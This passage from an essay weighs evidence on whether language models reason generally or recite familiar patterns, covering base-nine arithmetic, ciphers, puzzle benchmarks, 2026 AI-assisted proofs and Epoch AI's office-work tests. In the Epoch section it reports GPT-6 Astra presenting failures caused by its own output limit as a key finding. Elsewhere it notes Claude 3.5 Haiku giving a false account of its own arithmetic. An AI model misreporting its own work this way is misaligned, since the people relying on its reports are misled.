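Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks. In arithmetic, they changed the number base. Addition in base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8, works as it does in base ten, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 35 + 46, 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the right column is 2 and 1 carries to the left. There, 3, 4 and 1 make 8, so the answer is 82, where base ten gives 81.

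The table shows how often GPT-4, the best model they tested, added two-digit numbers correctly.

| Base | No request for steps | Asked to reason step by step | Also given 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the number after a given one in base nine 90% of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer in text. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than the size of the change. This pattern also fits the evidence from inside smaller models, since a circle with period 10 gives the last digit of a sum in base ten but not in base nine.

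However, the worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base nine without changing its weights, so the model could adapt its method to some extent. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Newer models do much better in other bases. In a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. A reasoning trace in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows one way models can do this. To add 66 and 50 in base seven, the model uses the method taught in school but carries at seven instead of ten. It writes that 6 plus 5 is eleven, divides by seven, writes down the remainder of 4 and carries 1.

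Models that write out their steps still make mistakes, but not always because they fall back on the familiar method. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 added 411 and 421200 in base five and wrote 422211 instead of 422111. Adding in base ten would have produced 421611. The model got one digit wrong but otherwise followed the rules of base five.

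Changed rules cause more trouble in longer tasks. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models short programs and a formal definition of the programming language, then asked them to predict the final values of each program's variables. One version of the definition swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. Another replaced the symbols with letters from a rare ancient script, which have no familiar meaning to interfere.

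When symbols had their ordinary meanings, the best accuracy was about 90%. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the symbols and made the programs more complex. Because this drop combines both changes, it doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar symbols alone. When models had to write out every step of a program's execution, the best reached only 35%. The models could follow an unfamiliar rule, but not reliably over many steps.

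### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Researchers can also keep the rule the same but make the correct answer a less likely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a natural sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

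Probability should make no difference here. A decoder that is unsure of its work could weigh candidate messages by Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message).

The last factor is how likely the message is as ordinary text. Only one message can produce a given rot-13 text, so the first factor is zero for every other message. The last factor therefore affects the answer only if the decoder is uncertain which letters the cipher text stands for.

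GPT-4's mistakes were what one would expect from such uncertainty. It decoded "owl" as "own" and "otters" as "others." With a rarer cipher that moves letters 10 places, it sometimes ignored the hidden message and produced a famous quotation, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this bias from the fact that developers train models to predict text. This is a good example of a deflationary argument that led to a specific, correct prediction.

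The same group then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did much better than GPT-4 but had a similar bias.

o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on rare versions of common tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse order only 32% of the time. o1-preview's two scores were close, though a difference reappeared when all the words began with "i," which made sorting harder. o1-preview also used far more reasoning tokens on some rare versions than on the common ones, even when its answers were correct. Training the model to reason greatly reduced the effect of familiarity but did not remove it.

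### School problems with an extra sentence

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, as we would expect if the original problems had been in their training data, although GPT-4o's score barely fell.

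Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview.

Models that subtract the five kiwis seem to be following a heuristic of using every number in the problem and subtracting after "but." This usually works on school problems, which seldom contain irrelevant numbers. Pupils learn the same habit, so a comparison with children would have helped show whether the models were unusually easy to distract.

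School problems are now too easy to separate the leading models, so researchers have moved on to mathematical olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses templates for these problems. One template has a triangle whose side lengths can be changed and a program that computes the right answer for each set of lengths. GPT-5.2 solved the original every time, but only 60% of the time after a rewording that left the mathematics unchanged. On another problem, harmless typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%.

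The organizers chose these cases to show that their method can make strong models fail, so the cases don't represent typical performance. But they show that a model can solve a very hard problem and still be sensitive to its wording. Entrants in the competition must predict, from a model's internal activity or other signals, which of its correct answers will stay correct after such changes. The organizers' early attempts were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models contain some useful information for making these predictions, but it is hard to extract.

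### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, another team at Apple, varied the size of four puzzles without changing their rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and checked every move with a simulator.

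On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models were better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning traces grew longer, but they began to shorten shortly before accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

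The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a coauthor. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but other critics made the same main points.

The first concerns the length of the answer. To move n disks, a player must move the top n − 1 disks, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. A model that has to print every move will run out of space when n is large enough, even if its method is correct. It may also end its output early with a note that the pattern continues, which could explain the shorter traces.

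The limit was about 64,000 tokens and each move takes about ten, so a complete list of moves would fit for up to 12 disks. But as Marcus pointed out at the time, Claude's accuracy was below 80% at seven disks and close to zero at eight, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. The limit can explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not the drop in accuracy at seven and eight disks.

A better defense is that longer lists give a model more chances to make an error. If it gets each move right with the same probability q, its chance of a perfect list for n disks is q raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. The table starts from a success rate of 80% at seven disks.

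| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Perfect lists expected from constant slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 17% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost none |

Even a model that uses the right procedure should therefore fail on large puzzles. But a constant error rate per move would give 64% accuracy at eight disks, and Claude's accuracy fell much faster. Perhaps errors became more common as the list of moves grew. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that many models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones. But reasoning models largely avoided this problem, so it may not explain Claude's results.

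Lawsen's second point was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. They should have left those puzzles out. But the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, so the length of the solution can't explain this failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare online, which fits the interpolation form of the deflationary view.

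Third, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves, and they wrote one that worked for 15 disks. A skeptic can answer that this program is in many textbooks, so writing it may only require memory, and that the models failed even when the prompt contained the procedure. But that failure was in carrying out a procedure rather than finding one. A coding agent could run the program instead of listing the moves itself, so the failure is weaker evidence about a model with its harness than about the model alone.

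Later work supports this distinction. MAKER, a 2025 system by Meyerson and colleagues, split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves. It gave a small model the strategy and the current position, sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by voting. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This shows that a system built around a model need not collapse on long lists of moves, but not that the model could have planned the solution, because people supplied the strategy and the method of checking. Individual models have also improved. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simple running calculation in one response.

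### Right answers from invalid reasoning

The shorter traces in the Apple experiments matter only if a trace records how the model solves the problem. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues questioned whether it does in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a standard search algorithm called A*, and the correct path. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check whether each step in the model's trace was valid.

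The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then trained other models with traces taken from different mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the problem being solved. These models found paths about as well as the ones trained on correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

The experiment shows that a trace can resemble a search without being one, and that a correct answer doesn't prove the steps before it were valid. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, although it gave that account after the answer. Skeptics can fairly say that a convincing trace doesn't prove general reasoning.

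Traces may still help models reach correct answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Millière and Buckner note that writing intermediate text lets a transformer solve problems that need more successive steps than it can do in a single pass. Some of the benefit might come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words, as the maze results suggest. But the maze models were small and learned one task by imitation, and a commercial model may well use what it writes.

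Researchers can test this by changing the trace. If they replace a carry of 1 with 0 and the next digit of the answer falls by one, the model was using the carry it had written. If the answer stays the same, the model either computed the digit another way or corrected the carry, and they would have to examine the model's internal computation to find out which.

### People make some of the same mistakes

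Defenders of language models often reply that people are also bad at unfamiliar versions of a problem. The Wason selection task is a famous example. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

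The task becomes much easier, although the logic is the same, when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Most people then see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the young person's drink. Psychologists call this difference a content effect.

The syllogism "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, but only 10% when the conclusions were unbelievable.

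According to Millière and Buckner, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models, like people, reasoned more accurately on both syllogisms and the Wason task when the logical answer was also the believable one. The models were also less confident on problems that people took longer to answer.

These results undermine the argument that content effects prove a system has no general capacity, since people show the same effects. But they don't establish that models have general capacity, because the same errors can have different causes. A model might have a general method for logic that its knowledge of the world sometimes overrides, as researchers found in the syllogism circuit. It might have no such method and choose whichever conclusions are believable. Or it might imitate mistakes that people with these biases made in its training text.

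Differences between people and models are often more informative. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in base nine under time pressure, but could answer correctly with enough time to check their work. They didn't test people, but this is plausible for adults who understand carrying. GPT-4 remained much worse in base nine than in base ten even when asked to work step by step. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions, practice and opportunity to check their answers.

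### How to tell a slip from a heuristic

A model's mistakes can reveal the cause of a drop in accuracy, which the size of the drop can't. In base nine, 35 + 46 is 82. A model that answers 81 has probably added in base ten, which suggests a habit tied to the familiar task. One that answers 72 has probably forgotten the carry, which suggests a slip in the right procedure. A researcher would need many such answers, since either could occur by chance.

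Repeated attempts provide another test. Suppose two models each get half of a set of sums right on the first try. One makes random slips, so it has an even chance of getting any sum right on each attempt. Its chance of solving a given sum at least once in K independent attempts is 1 − 0.5ᴷ, which is 97% for five attempts. The other uses a heuristic that always works on half of the sums and never on the rest, so it still solves only half after repeated attempts.

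Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested this by giving eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases seven and ten, using numbers of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Some models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many problems they had solved by the last. First-attempt accuracy therefore didn't distinguish occasional from persistent failure. Persistent failure doesn't prove that a model uses a heuristic, since it may be using a general procedure that is too long for it to finish. But a model that solves nearly every problem within a few attempts probably has the method.

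Some models will fit neither description neatly. When decoding ciphers, o1-preview succeeded on unlikely messages often enough to suggest that it could apply the rule, but it still made more mistakes when the correct answer was improbable. A model can follow a general procedure and still tend to err toward familiar text, so its user would have most reason to check the answer when the correct one is surprising.

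## What do solved research problems and ordinary office work show?

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem stops a model from reciting the answer, but the model may still have been trained on hundreds of similar problems. Solving an open research problem is better evidence against recall, because if nobody has found the answer, no training text contains it for the model to copy.

However, the problem has to be unsolved in private as well as in print, because even an unfinished manuscript can contain the decisive idea. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) describes a controversy over whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar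 breakthrough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians define the Riemann zeta function by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend it to nearly all complex numbers *s*. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of this function has a real part of ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* log *x*.

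In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the process it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* responded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from Claude's methods to a full proof. An AI then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October. This weaker hypothesis requires only that, for some number *c* below 1, no zero has a real part greater than *c*.

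On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he and Claude had found in about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the plan, starting from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point (*x*² has a zero of multiplicity two at 0). Derivatives give the multiplicity of a polynomial's zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a simplified setting where two ideas, one of them new, could be combined, and he guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem.

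Claude did much of the remaining work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The ideas in the simplified setting had led Alpöge and Claude to consider a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge says he has little mastery of this branch of number theory and released the proof before he fully understood the mathematics around it.

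Another proof may already have existed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. Claude could have copied from the draft only if someone gave it the text or its training data included it. Both arguments are now available, so mathematicians can check whether they use the same method.

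### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Alpöge's role makes it hard to say what Claude could have done alone. A result from October 2026 is more useful for that purpose. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*).

The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false in a way that makes the whole formula true. Here, making *a* and *c* true is enough. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. Computer scientists had found faster methods that take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, but each extra variable still multiplied the time by a fixed factor.

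Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was unavoidable. The hypothesis is that for some constant *c* above 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps. AI refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^(o(*n*)) steps, where o(*n*) is a quantity that grows more slowly than *n*. The average factor by which each variable multiplies the running time therefore falls toward 1 as the formula gets longer. The running time may still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

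OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This result is especially hard to explain as a preference for likely text. Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and only the proof was missing. For 3-SAT, the literature favored the wrong answer, since many published results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. GPT-4 had shown a bias toward likely text when it decoded ciphers, turning unlikely messages into likely ones. A model with a strong bias of that kind should have repeated the hypothesis instead of refuting it.

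### What a proof checker can and can't explain

Someone who holds the deflationary view can accept both results and attribute them to large-scale search, an exact checker that discards errors, recombination of published methods, and human guidance. Each of these played a part in at least some of the recent work.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This was far too much text to check by hand. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers from those communities used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and ran several separate programs to check its logic. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes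 a further check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A team at Anthropic, again using Claude, later rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed.

The checker gives people a reason to trust the proof, but it doesn't explain how the proof was found. If each line of the shorter version had only two plausible choices, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with more than 22,000 digits, and no computer could generate and check even a tiny fraction of them. Checking each line separately would make the search far smaller, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid, so it would accept endless true statements that don't help prove the theorem. Something still has to propose steps that are likely to be useful. Claude did this in these cases, together with Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis.

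Developers can also use a checker to improve a model during training, by scoring its attempts in reinforcement learning. The deflationary view is stronger here, because this training could explain why models are so good at mathematics in particular, though the resulting skill is in the model rather than the checker.

Search with a reliable score is not always enough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments that measured their progress. Their best technique achieved 15% of the improvement that the human one did. This may be partly because experiments are slower and noisier than proof checks, but the agents should still have done better if search and feedback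 were all that mattered.

Search is also hard to judge without knowing how often it fails. According to Williams, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems its systems had tried.

### Recombination and human guidance

The case that these results recombine earlier work is fairly strong. Alpöge's proof builds on Stepanov's, and Rubinstein has listed the published results that the Lean version uses. Anthropic also said that Claude's August paper drew on decades of earlier research. The main idea for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems to have been within reach of existing methods, since simpler refutations exist and two companies' systems refuted the hypothesis in the same month.

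However, people had the same published methods and had not found these combinations. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Finding a new connection is a form of recombination, and Tao counted it among the reasons for valuing the problem. So calling the proof recombination doesn't make it routine. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for mathematicians to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

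Calling what models do "recombination" also did little to help people predict what would happen. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium problems by the end of 2026. Each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. If models can recombine any published methods, a skeptic needs to say in advance which problems recombination will not solve.

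Human guidance explains part of the Riemann result. Without Alpöge's plan, Claude might have spent those six weeks on something hopeless. But Alpöge can't have directed every step of an argument that he hadn't mastered. Claude had failed on its own in August, and Alpöge, who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, had not solved it without Claude. Their contributions are therefore as hard to separate as those of a model and its harness.

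If Anthropic's account is right, human guidance explains much less of the 3-SAT result, because people built and trained the model but nobody gave it the idea for the algorithm. The August work on the zeta function is an intermediate case, since a person chose the topic but Claude proved something other than what the person had asked for. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says this showed that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it."

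### Physics without a proof checker

Models can also succeed in fields that have no formal checker, such as theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in that field, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 each.

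Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first because they disagreed with the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors. A model can't get a correct answer by copying an incorrect one, so these cases are good evidence against recall. The low cost also rules out search on the scale a company might devote to a famous problem. Fifty problems is a small sample, but a model that could solve only 89% of such problems would have about a 2% chance of getting 49 or more right.

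The model therefore does not need a formal checker while it works. It can apply physicists' informal checks itself, such as whether the units match and whether a formula gives the known result in a simple case. Its developers may also have trained it on many physics problems with known answers. The problems it solved were all well defined, because someone had already decided what to calculate, which is often the harder part of research.

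### Epoch AI's test of its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on less well-defined work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

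Epoch's staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

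A model can meet 82% of requirements and still pass few tasks, because it passes a task only if it meets every requirement. If a task had 20 requirements and the model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would pass the whole task about 2% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it would pass about two-thirds of the time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of what went wrong in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and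 struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The result that no model passed any task is slightly misleading. Epoch had removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Models will always seem to fail every task on a test that drops tasks once models can do them.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI's work with a paid professional's on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. The best model, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out, so models are improving quickly from a low level.

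### Three explanations for the unevenness

One model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet another in the same family makes a bad chart. Perhaps such a model has separate skills that happen to share a network. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Differences between models provide some support for separate skills. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, but were 17 points apart on its office tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a smaller gap of the same kind between math and software engineering, even though both fields have clear right answers.

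Another explanation is a lack of feedback in training. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code millions of times, but no program can reliably judge whether a chart is cluttered or a finding is important. This fits Epoch's observation that models did better on clearly defined tasks. It would also explain why models preferred their own work to better human work. If a model can't recognize quality, it also has no standard to guide its revisions.

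The following table compares feedback during the task with the results.

| Work | Feedback available during the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Lean can check each step | Proved by Alpöge and Claude |
| Physics calculations | No formal checker | 49 of 50 correct |
| Inventing a training technique | Experiments give a score | At most 15% of the human technique's gain |
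| Epoch's office tasks | None from people | At most 82% of requirements met, no task passed |

The amount of feedback during a task doesn't explain which attempts succeeded, because the physics problems provided little and the training technique provided plenty. Feedback in earlier training might explain it, since developers can easily collect physics problems with known answers, while a complete research project takes far longer to run and score. The video game Slay the Spire is a partial exception. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win about 85%. The game has exact rules and a clear winner, so a well-defined goal isn't always enough.

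These two explanations are compatible, and together they support the deflationary view. If a model needs thousands of graded examples for each new kind of work, it has many trained skills and limited general capacity, much as the interpolation form predicts. A good test would be to train a model with feedback on some kinds of office work and see whether it gets better at others. Fable's average rose by 17 points between Epoch's two rounds, but outsiders don't know what Anthropic changed in training.

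The models may also have lacked context. Employees know who reads their reports, what their boss disliked last time and which unwritten rules matter. Epoch gave the models about as much context as a new employee would get, but new employees can ask questions, and few are expected to meet every standard alone on a first attempt. Epoch didn't test any new employees for comparison. Still, missing context can't explain why Astra misread its own experiment, because it had set the limit itself and the empty answers were in its results.

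### Human experts are uneven too

A brilliant number theorist may be a poor designer, and nobody concludes that the theorist lacks general intelligence. At Epoch, several specialists share the work that the tasks covered, so each model was being compared with a whole team. Within mathematics, the models' abilities may even vary less from branch to branch than people's do. Alpöge needed Claude's knowledge of a branch of number theory close to his own, and few mathematicians know as many branches as the proof required.

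But Astra's gaps are in different places from a human expert's. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and an expert's weaknesses are usually in subjects the expert hasn't practiced. Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment was in research, close to its greatest strengths. A physicist who could do nearly all the calculations in *TheoPhysEval* would probably suspect the equipment if a fifth of the measurements came back blank.

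Astra might well have identified the problem if someone had asked whether the limit could have caused the empty answers. If so, it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, like the older model that could explain rhyme but ended its own line with the wrong word. A junior researcher might make the same mistake once, but after a colleague pointed it out, they would probably check for similar faults in later experiments, including ones unrelated to language models. Epoch gave the models one attempt and no feedback, so the test couldn't measure whether they would learn from a correction.

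## What would count as evidence of more general capacity?

Epoch's test gave no feedback, and whether that matters depends on what general intelligence is. Such a test can measure general intelligence if it means being good at many kinds of work, but misses most of it if it means being able to learn new kinds. Researchers have proposed definitions of both sorts, and the same two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on which definition is used.

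### Reward across all environments

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person.
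- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a game, an exam or a job.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer.
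- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of its description. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers and continues with 58.

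By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The simple program gets some reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue excels only at chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend somewhat on the reference computer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for the definition. Researchers still use the measure as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as an increase in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

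### Efficiency in learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes intelligence from the skill it produces. Developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

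He measures this last factor, generalization difficulty, with program lengths:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S).

S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length. T is the shortest program that would have done best on the training examples, and H(S | T) is the length of the instructions needed to produce S from T. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and 200 bits of instructions are enough to turn T into S. The difficulty is then 0.2. If T already does the task well enough, the difficulty is zero. Leaving out some weights, a system that learns a task gets credit of roughly

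GD / (prior knowledge + experience).

A system that learns the same task from half the knowledge and experience gets twice the credit.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized, so researchers should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. If general intelligence meant being good at everything, no person would have it. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest.

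### Breadth and level

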